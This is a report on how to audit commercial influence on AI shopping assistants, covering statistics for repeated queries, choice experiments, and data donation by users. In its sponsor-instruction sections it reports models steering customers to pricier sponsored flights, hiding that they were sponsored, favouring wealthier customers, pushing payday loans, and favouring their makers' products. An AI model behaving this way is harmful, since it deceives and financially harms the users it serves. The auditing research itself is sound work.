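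Adding the instructions in the API did not explain the difference in accuracy. Across 45 comparisons, the average size of the gap between the app and the API only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4, and in some cases the instructions made the gap much larger. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.3% in the app and 88.3% in the API, but 63.0% in the API with the added instructions. The circulated text of the instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, so this experiment does not rule out an effect of the real ones.

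Changing the temperature or limiting sampling to the most likely tokens made no significant difference to accuracy in any of eight tests. Changing how long the model reasoned had an effect in one of eight. The remaining gap between the app and the API could come from a different model version, routing or later processing of the answer, none of which outsiders can observe. The tests also ran without web search, merchants' product data or memory, all of which a shopping audit would have to reproduce.

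### What an API audit can still show

An API audit is the right method if the product being tested uses the API, such as a shop's own laptop adviser built on OpenAI's model. The results apply directly to what the shop's customers see if the auditor uses the shop's instructions and settings.

For ChatGPT itself, the API is best used to look for effects that the auditor can later confirm in the app. For example, an auditor could try 50 descriptions of a laptop through the API and then test the three most influential ones in the app. Sending 10,000 requests through an API is fairly easy, and the auditor can specify a model version and repeat the test later. Some APIs also list more of the pages that a search returned than the app does.

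A positive result in the API is stronger evidence about the app than a negative one. If the model favours a laptop brand in the API, it may well do so in the app too, because the two use similar models. If it shows no favouritism in the API, the app could still have some, because an API test leaves out ads and other parts of the app. OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers applies to the app, so only a test in the app can check it.

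Large differences also carry over from the API to the app better than small ones. In the Stanford study, the seven systems scored between about 12% and 63% on one test of factual knowledge, and their order in the API closely matched their order in the app, with a correlation of 0.96. On another test they all scored between about 92% and 96%, and the correlation was only 0.11. If an API audit finds that an assistant names one laptop brand ten times as often as another, the app will probably show a difference in the same direction, but a lead of two percentage points may vanish or reverse.

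### How many answers an audit needs

ChatGPT's answers to "a good laptop under 1,000 euros" vary between repeats. One laptop might appear in 30% of answers and another in 4%, and an auditor can only estimate these rates from a sample. A screenshot proves that an answer can occur. This is enough to show an incorrect price label, but not to show that ChatGPT favours a brand. OpenAI could not refute a well-measured bias with a screenshot either.

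SparkToro's researchers found that how often a brand appeared was more consistent than its position in the list. Search Engine Land's summary goes further and calls positions effectively meaningless. That is true of a single answer, but auditors can estimate how often a shop comes first the same way they estimate how often it appears.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ChatGPT recommends a laptop more often once its maker starts to advertise. The comparison has two arms, one for answers before the campaign and one for answers during it. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 35% (the power). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for such calculations. If all the answers are independent, it reduces to:

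n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The first bracket reflects the significance level and the power, and the second is the sum of the two arms' single-answer variances. The 0.05 is the rise to detect. The test therefore needs about 1,370 answers per arm, or 2,740 in total. At the Stanford study's pace of 150 queries every three hours, this would take about 55 hours.

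Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. In the previous section's test of accounts with and without ads, the expected difference was only about two percentage points. Detecting a rise of that size, from 30% to 32%, takes about 8,400 independent answers per arm.

Asking the same question 1,370 times in each arm works if the auditor only wants to know about that question. A claim about laptop requests in general needs many different requests, because the auditor learns little about the others by repeating one. If ChatGPT names the laptop in 80% of answers about gaming and 5% of answers about office work, the auditor won't discover the difference by collecting a thousand more answers about gaming.

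Statisticians call answers to the same query a cluster. With K answers per query, the effective sample size is:

effective sample = total answers / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between queries. In one of Miller's examples, ρ is one third. If an auditor asks 137 queries ten times each, the divisor is 1 + 9/3, or 4, and the 1,370 answers are worth only about 340 independent ones. The smallest effect the test can reliably detect is then 10 percentage points, double the 5 it would be with 1,370 independent answers. Even with unlimited repeats, each query would be worth no more than three independent answers.

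Ignoring the clusters makes a result look more precise than it is. Miller found that the correct margin of error on one reading test was about three times the margin calculated without accounting for clusters. The 351 ChatGPT answers in the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would be equivalent to about 210 independent answers if ρ were one third. The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole queries when they calculated their margins of error. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does the same. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends models that estimate each source of variation explicitly.

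The auditor can recover much of the lost precision by using every query in both arms. A gaming request may produce the laptop far more often than an office request, but this difference disappears when the auditor compares each request with itself. In Miller's full formula, n is the number of queries:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between repeats of a query in each arm, δ is the effect to detect, and ω² is the variance across queries of the true difference between the arms. ω² is small if queries with a high rate in one arm also have a high rate in the other. The table applies the formula to the rise from 30% to 35%, with ρ at one third and a correlation of 0.9 between a query's rates in the two arms.

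| Design | Queries needed | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries in each arm, one answer each | 1,370 per arm | 1,370 |
| Different queries in each arm, ten answers each | 550 per arm | 5,500 |
| Same queries in both arms, one answer each | 960 | 960 |
| Same queries in both arms, ten answers each | 140 | 1,400 |

Auditors with plenty of realistic queries should ask each one once in both arms. If they have only 140 good queries, ten repeats of each are enough, provided both arms use the same queries. The correlation may be lower than 0.9, however. If advertising helped the laptop in some requests and hurt it in others, the correlation might be 0.5, and the ten-repeat design would need about 320 queries instead of 140.

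An auditor can't know ρ in advance and should estimate it from a small pilot. Żatuchin calculates the number of repeats needed to tell queries apart reliably by dividing the variance between repeats by the variance between queries and multiplying by four. This gave one or two repeats for 250 distinct questions about brands. For five versions of one question about gifts, the estimate was too uncertain to support any number.

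The paper warrants caution because Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and because the first version recommended fixed numbers of repeats that came partly from synthetic data. The current version withdraws those numbers.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature in the API to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. Suppose the model's next word has a 30% chance of being one laptop's name and a 60% chance of being a rival's. At a temperature of zero, it will always be the rival's, so the test would show no change even if advertising raised the first laptop's probability to 35%.

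### When a language model labels the answers

An audit with thousands of answers needs software to read them. Simple labels cause few problems. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract the chosen option from each response, and a human reviewer agreed with the result in 98.7% of 1,280 cases. Most of the 1,280 were responses that the software had marked as wrong or unreadable, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it marked wrong answers as correct.

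Judging the wording of a recommendation is harder. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna label the answers in their study, then compared a sample with labels that three people had agreed on. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The α was 0.882 for the list of recommended products, 0.776 for first-person preferences and 0.698 for calling a product "best". It was only 0.079 for whether an answer was an unranked list, so the researchers left that label out of their results. The samples were small, with 46 answers for the product lists and 56 for most other labels.

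An α of 0.776 is good enough to support a gap as large as 79% against 7%. It is less adequate for the finding that presentation changes between repeats, because labelling errors look like changes. If three answers all state a first-person preference and the labeller misreads 5% of answers at random, all three labels will match only about 86% of the time, so about 14% of queries will seem to change when none did. The real error rate was probably lower, since only 5% of queries seemed to change in AI Overviews, but some of the 21% for ChatGPT may be labelling error.

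Random errors also hide real effects. Let s be the share of true recommendations that the labeller recognises, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as recommendations. The difference that the auditor observes is then:

observed difference = (s − f) × true difference

If s is 90% and f is 5%, a true rise of 5 percentage points appears as a rise of 4.25 points, and the test needs about 1,910 independent answers per arm instead of 1,370.

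Collecting more answers does not correct a labeller's bias. If a labeller rates praise for famous brands as warmer than the same praise for unknown ones, it will repeat that error in every answer, and famous brands are often advertisers. When Messing analysed safety ratings by three language models, the choice of model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimate and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. Margins of error that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in the applications Messing studied.

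Using three labelling models and three versions of the instructions cut the error in the safety ratings by about half, at nine times the cost. But models can share a bias, so an auditor also needs people to label a random sample of answers from each arm, without knowing which arm each answer came from. If the software recognises 90% of recommendations in one arm and 80% in the other, a true rate of 35% in both arms will appear to differ by 3.5 percentage points.

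## Controlled experiments on what sways the choice

Repeating a request shows how often an assistant names a particular laptop, but not why. The laptop may be cheap, well reviewed and made by a famous company that advertises, and an outsider usually can't change one of these without changing the others. In a controlled experiment, researchers write the catalogue themselves. They vary each product's price, rating, position, brand and sponsorship independently and at random, show a set of products to a language model, and record which one it chooses.

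If a coin toss decides which laptops carry a "Sponsored" label, the labelled laptops will on average have the same price, rating and position on the page as the others. Any difference in how often the model chooses them must then come from the label or from chance.

### Estimating what each factor is worth

Researchers often analyse such data with a conditional logit model, which *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) traces to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974. The probability that the language model chooses product i is:

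P(i) = exp(b·x_i) / Σ_j exp(b·x_j)

Here x_i lists the product's attributes and b lists their weights. The product's score, b·x_i, is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The denominator sums over all the products on offer. The formula has the same form as the one for drawing tokens, with products in place of tokens. Software then finds the weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

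Suppose an experiment with laptops produces these (invented) weights: −0.8 for every 100 euros of price, +0.4 for every 0.1 stars, +0.6 for first place in the list and +0.2 if the seller pays the assistant's maker a commission. The table applies them to three laptops, with scores relative to laptop B.

| Laptop | Price | Rating | Place in list | Commission | Score | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
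| A | 900 euros | 4.5 | First | No | 0.2 | 40% |
| B | 850 euros | 4.5 | Second | No | 0 | 33% |
| C | 850 euros | 4.4 | Third | Yes | −0.2 | 27% |

Without the commission, C's score would be −0.4 and its chance would fall to 23%. To express the effect in money, the auditor divides the weight of the commission by the weight of the price:

0.2 / 0.8 × 100 euros = 25 euros

A seller who pays the commission can therefore charge 25 euros more and still have the same chance of being chosen. First place is worth 75 euros by the same calculation.

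Suppose the company says that price is a factor and that payment plays no part. The negative weight on price supports the first claim, a responsiveness claim. The second is an exclusion claim, which means the commission should have zero weight. If the estimated commission weight of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.30, or from 13 to 37 euros if the price weight is exact. The interval excludes zero, so the exclusion claim is wrong for this experiment. If the estimate had been 0.02 with the same standard error, the auditor could have reported that a commission was probably worth less than 15 euros. Most readers will find an amount in euros easier to judge than a difference in percentage points.

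The formula assumes that the ratio between two products' chances of being chosen does not depend on what else is on the list. Under this assumption, the assistant is 1.22 times as likely to choose laptop A as laptop B, whether the list contains three laptops or thirty. This is doubtful if the list also includes a near-copy of B, which would probably take more of its share from B than from A. The weights therefore describe lists like those in the experiment and may not hold for very different ones.

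### Position, labels and descriptions

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used this method in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* to test shopping agents, which choose a product and put it in the basket themselves. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 pages, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts, and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They asked three models to choose a good product for a typical person.

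The first three rows of the table show what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance. The last two convert the published weights into prices.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance with a rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
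| Price rise that a move to the top row makes up for | about 113% | about 91% | 17% |
| Price cut needed to make up for a "Sponsored" label | 8% | 14% | 11% |

The price equivalents are percentages because the researchers used the logarithm of the price. For the "Sponsored" label with GPT-4.1, the calculation is exp(−0.248/1.612) ≈ 0.86, so a sponsored seller would have to charge 14% less to keep the same chance of being chosen.

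All three models preferred the top row, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and strong position effects remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a measured position effect may not hold after a model is updated.

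An assistant also receives search results and product data in some order. If ChatGPT reacts to order as strongly as GPT-4.1 did, a laptop's place in a data provider's list could matter as much as a very large discount. OpenAI does not mention order, although its phrase "factors like" allows for factors it does not list. Under EU law, a company would struggle to argue that a factor with that much influence was not one of the main parameters.

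The penalty for sponsored products is only partly reassuring. The label in the mock shop meant that a seller had paid the shop, so GPT-4.1's reaction to it is not evidence of how ChatGPT treats companies that pay OpenAI. Agents also rarely see such a label. *Ads for Agents* examined 6,499 ads returned in November 2026 by public tool servers, which supply agents with data and services, and found that only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. The paper also cites a study by Wadi and Ma in which the penalty weakened when the agent was told in its hidden instructions that it worked for a booking platform.

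Allouah and colleagues also tested whether sellers could gain from rewriting a product description. They gave a second model the page and the products' market shares, and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. The product's share then rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the 24 rewrites had no significant effect, while one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points. That gain is probably partly due to luck, since it was the largest of 24. The gains may also shrink if every seller rewrites their descriptions this way.

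A company that advertises may be recommended more often simply because its marketing agency has also rewritten its product pages. An experiment can separate the effect of payment from that of the descriptions by assigning the two independently, which an auditor who only observes ChatGPT can't do.

Even large experiments can miss commercially important effects. The estimate of the "Sponsored" label's weight for Claude came from 3,756 choices and had a standard error of 0.068. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a test can reliably detect a weight of 2.8 standard errors, or 0.19. In money, this is:

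exp(0.19 / 1.623) − 1 ≈ 12%

On a 1,000-euro laptop, an effect worth 50 euros would probably have gone unnoticed.

### When the model always picks the same product

Very strong effects are also hard to measure. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave models sets of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, review count and ingredients. One product had a real brand name and nine had invented names. If the models had ignored the name, each product would have received about 10% of the recommendations. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash never recommended an invented brand. The result shows that a familiar name matters, but not how much more the real brand could cost before the models recommended another product.

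Under the choice model, if two products differ only in a claim with weight b, the chance of choosing the one with the claim is 1/(1 + exp(−b)). A weight of 6 gives 99.8% and a weight of 12 gives more than 99.99%. In 144 trials, the assistant would probably choose the product with the claim every time at either weight, even though one weight is twice the other.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of the descriptions. They then raised the price of the favoured product until the model chose it only half the time. The data cover 113,472 trials with seven models.

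At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones with the sentence "Only a few left in stock" in 95% of trials, but the preference disappeared once they cost 1.6% more. It chose headphones described as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers in all 144 trials, and kept preferring them until they cost 12.9% more, or about $17 on a $130 pair. When one pair said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", the preference was weaker at equal prices, at 72%, but lasted until the preferred pair cost 22.3% more. An auditor who tested only equal prices would have ranked the stock warning above the claim about returns.

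Such preferences aren't necessarily biased. A shopper may reasonably pay more for a product that many people have bought, and the experiment stipulated that the claims were true. But the two sentences about returns give the same information, so a preference between them is harder to defend.

A price equivalent is a ratio, and it can be large because price has little effect on the model's choices. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Amazon's Nova Micro chose it in 44% of trials, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Nova Micro also kept choosing the best-seller when it cost more than twice as much as the other product. Auditors should therefore report the weight of price next to every price equivalent and be careful when comparing assistants.

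Both experiments with matched products also depend on shuffling the product order. Llama-3.1-8B chose whichever product came first in about 97% of trials. Since each product came first half the time, each was chosen about 50% of the time, the same rate that indifference would produce. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) found a similar problem when two OpenAI models chose between software tools. With identical descriptions, the models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

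The exact figures deserve some caution because rewording the task changed the price equivalents of the strongest claims by up to about 8 percentage points. The value of the best-seller claim also ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. An auditor could fairly conclude that the best-seller claim is worth more than a stock warning, but not that it is worth $17 on every pair.

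### Instructions to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed the commercial influence in the hidden instructions, whereas the experiments above placed it in the catalogue. Each of 23 models acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site and had to suggest a flight from New York to Mumbai, given two options. One cost $500 to $699, and the other, with one of three randomly chosen sponsors, cost $1,200 to $1,500. The instructions were to prioritise the sponsors' flights, guide customers towards them or favour them, depending on which of three wordings was used.

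Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Changing the wording of the instructions made no significant difference.

View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that this only shows that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. The first objection is right for ChatGPT, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its instructions contain anything similar. But models given the same instructions behaved very differently, so following instructions can't be the whole explanation. The second objection is weaker, because the sponsors were chosen at random and so were no better on average than the other airlines, although a model might take a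 high price as a sign of quality.

Measuring the effect of the instructions also requires subtracting the rate without them from the 83%. That rate would presumably be low for a flight that costs twice as much and has a similar schedule, but there was no control group to confirm this.

#### Wealthy and less wealthy customers

On average, the models recommended the sponsor to 64.1% of well-off customers and 48.6% of less well-off ones. Wu and colleagues conveyed wealth through the customer's circumstances, such as a job as a neurosurgeon or in a warehouse. However, the well-off customers wanted to fly to Mumbai for a concert, a holiday or a visit to friends, while the others had to deal with a landlord, a family emergency or a problem at work. The gap therefore combines the effects of wealth and the reason for travelling. Sock-puppet audits have the same problem when their accounts send different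 requests.

A follow-up that stated the customer's wealth in dollars gives better evidence. Most models responded to the amount. In a later replication on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 1% commission, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 15% for customers with $500 to 71% for those with $5,000 and 93% for those with $200,000. Most of the rise came between $500 and $5,000 and may be a sensible reaction to what people can afford, since a customer with $500 could not have paid for the sponsored flight, but affordability is a less natural explanation for the rise from 71% to 93%.

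The size of the commission mattered much less. In the same replication, raising it from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. An auditor who varied only the commission might conclude that money doesn't influence the model, even though a one-sentence instruction to favour sponsors has a very large effect.

#### Undisclosed sponsorship

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. All the models sometimes brought up the sponsored flight, and when they did, they left out that it was sponsored 65% of the time on average. For GPT-5.1, the rate was between 81% and 99%, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting. Claude 4.5 Opus was one of the models least likely to recommend the sponsor in the first test, but its rate here was at least 95%. The models left out the price less often, at 21% on average, and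 the researchers found no false statements about the flights.

The instructions did not ask the models to disclose sponsorship, so a company could probably improve these rates by adding a sentence that does. But instructions do not always work as intended, so a company that tells its assistant to put users first still has to test whether it does. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most became less likely to recommend the sponsor, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally became more likely to, often recommending it more than 90% of the time.

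### A replication and its hidden choices

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments a month later on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They worked from the published description, and their first attempt gave badly wrong results because of three choices the description did not cover.

One source of error was the length limit for the judge, the language model that labels the answers. With a limit of 64 tokens, a judge that reasons before it answers ran out of tokens and returned nothing. The software counted these cases as unclear, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of about 65%. Another error arose because some models put their reply in a field meant for reasoning, where the software didn't look, so it saved an empty text.

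The third was whether the judge could see the model's reasoning. The reasoning often repeated the word "sponsoring" from the hidden instructions, and the judge counted this as disclosure even though the customer would never have seen it. Sponsorship appeared to go undisclosed in 3% of cases, compared with about 96% in the original study.

The main result held up after the researchers fixed these problems. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to well-off customers, but the replication used the same two sets of requests as the original study, so it shares that study's weakness on this point.

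The results still depended heavily on which model judged the answers. GPT-4o labelled 47% of them as sponsored recommendations, while GPT-4o mini labelled 71% of the same answers that way. A company accused of favouring sponsors could therefore dispute the figure without disputing the answers themselves. Auditors should publish the answers and the labelling code with their results, so that others can relabel the answers.

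### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also tested four short additions a customer could make to the request. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight with each addition.

| Customer's addition | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
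| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. With the open-weight models, that instruction worked nearly as well on its own, so most of the improvement probably came from the clear rule rather than the table. To test the table's effect separately, researchers would have to ask for a table and then let the model choose the flight it considers best.

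The result suggests that laptop shoppers can protect themselves by asking for a table with the price, memory, battery life and seller of each option, stating a rule for choosing, and checking the prices on the sellers' pages. The rule matters because asking for "the best laptop" lets the assistant decide what counts as best.

This defence works only on the options in the table. In the experiment, the researchers supplied both flights, so the cheaper one was always there. But ChatGPT finds the laptops itself and may leave a good one out, which a shopper couldn't tell from the table. The shopper could partly make up for this by adding a few models from an independent review.

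It also does little for people who aren't comparing prices. In another test, customers described a financial emergency to a model instructed to promote sponsors when this would benefit the user. The sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned such a loan or lender in all 200 trials, according to a keyword search. The search also counted warnings, but a manual check suggested that these made up less than 2% of the matches. In the original study, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted the lenders, so a model can learn to refuse.

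### Products from the assistant's own maker

An assistant might also favour its maker's products without being told to. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI models for tasks such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning, then compared the rankings with the ranked models' benchmark results. On average, models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency.

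The effect is small, and benchmarks don't measure everything that makes a product good. Still, a flaw in the benchmarks would not easily explain why each company's models overrated a different set of products. A more innocent explanation is that a company's models learn more about its products during training. An experiment could test this by randomly swapping the company names on otherwise identical product descriptions. If a model still favoured products labelled with its own company's name, better information about those products could not be the reason.

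Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found a much larger effect among coding agents, which write software and often have to choose another company's tools. Given a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's developer kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex nearly always used OpenAI's. When the researchers told the agents that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. Familiarity might explain the initial choices, but it less convincingly explains why Claude ignored a direct statement about quality.

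OpenAI does not compete with laptop makers, so these findings matter little for the laptop request. They matter more when someone asks which AI subscription to buy, or asks Gemini to recommend a phone, since Google makes phones. The EU rule requiring a company to describe special treatment of its own products was written for deliberate choices, and it is unclear whether it covers a preference that a model picked up in training.

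### From the experiment to the deployed assistant

These experiments can show that something could sway a model, but not that it does so in the product. If a sentence researchers wrote in favour of sponsors changes half of a model's recommendations, OpenAI can't point to the model itself as protection against commercial pressure. But the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers, because the sentence came from the researchers.

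The models are also changing quickly. Wu and colleagues tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.1, and Buecheler and colleagues still used GPT-4o as their main model in October 2026, when free ChatGPT users already had GPT-5.6 Luna. Position and wording have affected the choice in many models and probably do in newer ones too, but the size of each effect has varied too much to assume it will be the same in those models.

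The catalogue is a more basic limitation. In an experiment, every product is in front of the model, but a deployed assistant first has to find it or think of it:

P(recommended) = P(considered) × P(chosen | considered)

The choice model estimates only the last term. Suppose ChatGPT considers a laptop in 20% of conversations and chooses it in a quarter of those, so it recommends the laptop in 5% of all conversations. If paying for advertising raised the 20% to 40% without affecting the final choice, recommendations would double to 10%, but an experiment with a fixed catalogue would find that payment had no effect. The consideration stage could be especially important for ChatGPT if, as the marketer's analysis suggested, it comes up with product names before looking up their prices.

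A shopping agent also makes the final choice, whereas most ChatGPT users still choose for themselves after reading the answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much steering affects people's own choices. In two experiments, 2,012 participants picked an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, and the researchers secretly made a fifth of the books sponsored. People chose the sponsored books nearly three times as often when the chatbot actively promoted them as when a search engine placed them prominently. The experiments don't clearly show that this left people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and that the persuaded group was not significantly less likely to keep it.

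Auditors can make the experiments more realistic by running them in the app. They could paste four shops' offers for the same laptop into ChatGPT, with prices and order assigned at random, and ask where to buy it. The catalogue would still be artificial, but OpenAI's real instructions would apply. If one shop's name made up for a price 30 euros higher in the app but had no effect in the API, the cause could be a hidden instruction or a different model version. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against a hidden instruction, because the instruction might apply only to products that ChatGPT finds through its own shopping search.

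Sellers could help auditors run experiments that include the assistant's real search. For example, a group of shops could randomly choose half of their 300 laptop listings, rewrite the descriptions or cut the prices, and let auditors count how often ChatGPT recommends each listing over the following weeks. The assistant, its instructions and its search are all real, and only the change to the listings is experimental. The method works for anything a seller controls, including whether to buy ads. It can't vary OpenAI's instructions, training data or choice of data providers, which only OpenAI can change.

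## Data donation by real users

Researchers can learn what an assistant has told its real users by asking those users for copies of their records, a method known as data donation. Experiments and simulated accounts, by contrast, show how the assistant responds to requests from researchers. A donated ChatGPT history might contain a request for a laptop recommendation from two years ago in its original wording, the answer, and everything the user asked next.

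Researchers first used data donation on other platforms. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of ad targeting on Twitter and a 2024 study of how people watch TikTok videos, both of which relied on users' own data.

### Three ways to hand over records

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. ChatGPT users can request theirs through OpenAI's Privacy Portal or in ChatGPT's settings. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for exports requested in settings expires after 24 hours. Employees using ChatGPT through a Business or Enterprise workspace can't export their chats themselves. The export does not recover deleted chats and presumably omits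 temporary chats, since OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says they never enter the history.

A browser extension saves pages as the user sees them. *SearchLog* (Spina and Trippas, 2026) describes an extension for laboratory studies that records search queries, the order of results, AI-generated summaries, clicks and snapshots of pages. A version for ChatGPT could save the product cards and ads next to a laptop recommendation, along with data that the server sends to the browser but the page doesn't show. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) used such data to identify both candidate pages and the pages that ChatGPT cited. An extension can't record anything from before it was installed or from the phone app. People may also behave differently when they know they are being observed.

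Shared links are the easiest records to collect. Users can give a conversation its own web address, and *ShareChat* (2025) gathered such pages from five assistants. But people tend to share chats that are unusually funny, useful or shocking, and someone who sends a friend a link has not agreed to join a study. The pages are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that shared conversations from Perplexity and Grok kept separate fields for sources, but those from ChatGPT and Gemini had no direct equivalent in the data examined.

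### From consent to storage

Researchers who use exports first have to explain to donors what they are giving away. Before requesting their export, participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) read that their conversations could breach their confidentiality. They also had to accept that they could not have their histories deleted later, because the researchers kept no link between donors and data. This protects donors' identities, but donors who later remember telling ChatGPT something private, such as details about their marriage, can't withdraw it.

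The best time to remove private details is before the upload. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has an upload page that works in the donor's browser to extract only the conversations from the export, leaving out images, audio and billing files. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a script on the donor's device to remove names and email addresses.

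Such scripts can remove too little or too much. A message about a sister who teaches at the only school in a small village may identify her without a name, while software that looks for surnames might delete "Dell" from a laptop request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 conversations from 1,252 donors in the same four countries, with generic labels standing in for people and places. An auditor, however, may need the place to understand why ChatGPT suggested a particular shop.

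Researchers can also collect counts instead of conversations. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), participants ran a short program on their own export and reported only the number of queries. In a laptop audit, participants could report how many times each brand appeared. This would keep their conversations private from the researchers, but the researchers could not check the counts or read how ChatGPT described each laptop.

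Karnam and colleagues kept the donated data on secure servers and promised to delete it within three years of the project's end. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the conversations, so the text went only to a company that already had it. OpenAI does not use data from the type of account they used for training its models.

### A study of 300 ChatGPT histories

Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, between July 2025 and January 2026. Each needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Donors received $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for optional files. About half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. OpenAI offers data export in the United States too, although the GDPR does not normally protect people there.

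The histories contained 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns, each made up of a user's message and ChatGPT's answer. They ran from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average donor had been active for 714 days. Besides the text, the export held the time of each message, its content type and the model used. Optional files held thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, details of shared conversations, and files that users had uploaded or ChatGPT had generated. The researchers did not collect the file with the donor's name, email address and phone number.

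Only a small part of this material would be useful for auditing recommendations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Chatterji and colleagues in which about 2% of ChatGPT conversations sought product or service recommendations. If that share holds here, the 300 histories contain about 2,760 such conversations, or roughly nine per donor, and only some of those would be about laptops.

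The histories also end just before OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026, so they can't show whether ads influence answers. They record what ChatGPT recommended before it had ads. An auditor could ask the same people for a second donation and check whether companies that now advertise appear more often. Any change could also come from newer models or different products, so it would justify further tests but wouldn't prove that ads influenced the answers.

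### What the export leaves out

Karnam and colleagues' list of export fields does not include retrieved pages, product cards or ads. Two unofficial guides, *ChatGPT Export Format* and Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, list no separate file for ads or memory, though the second lists a file of tool messages, which might contain some search results. OpenAI has also changed the format. *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*, a post in its developer forum, reports that exports began to split conversations across several files in mid-February. An auditor should therefore first make a laptop request that produces sources, product cards and an ad, take screenshots, and compare them with the export.

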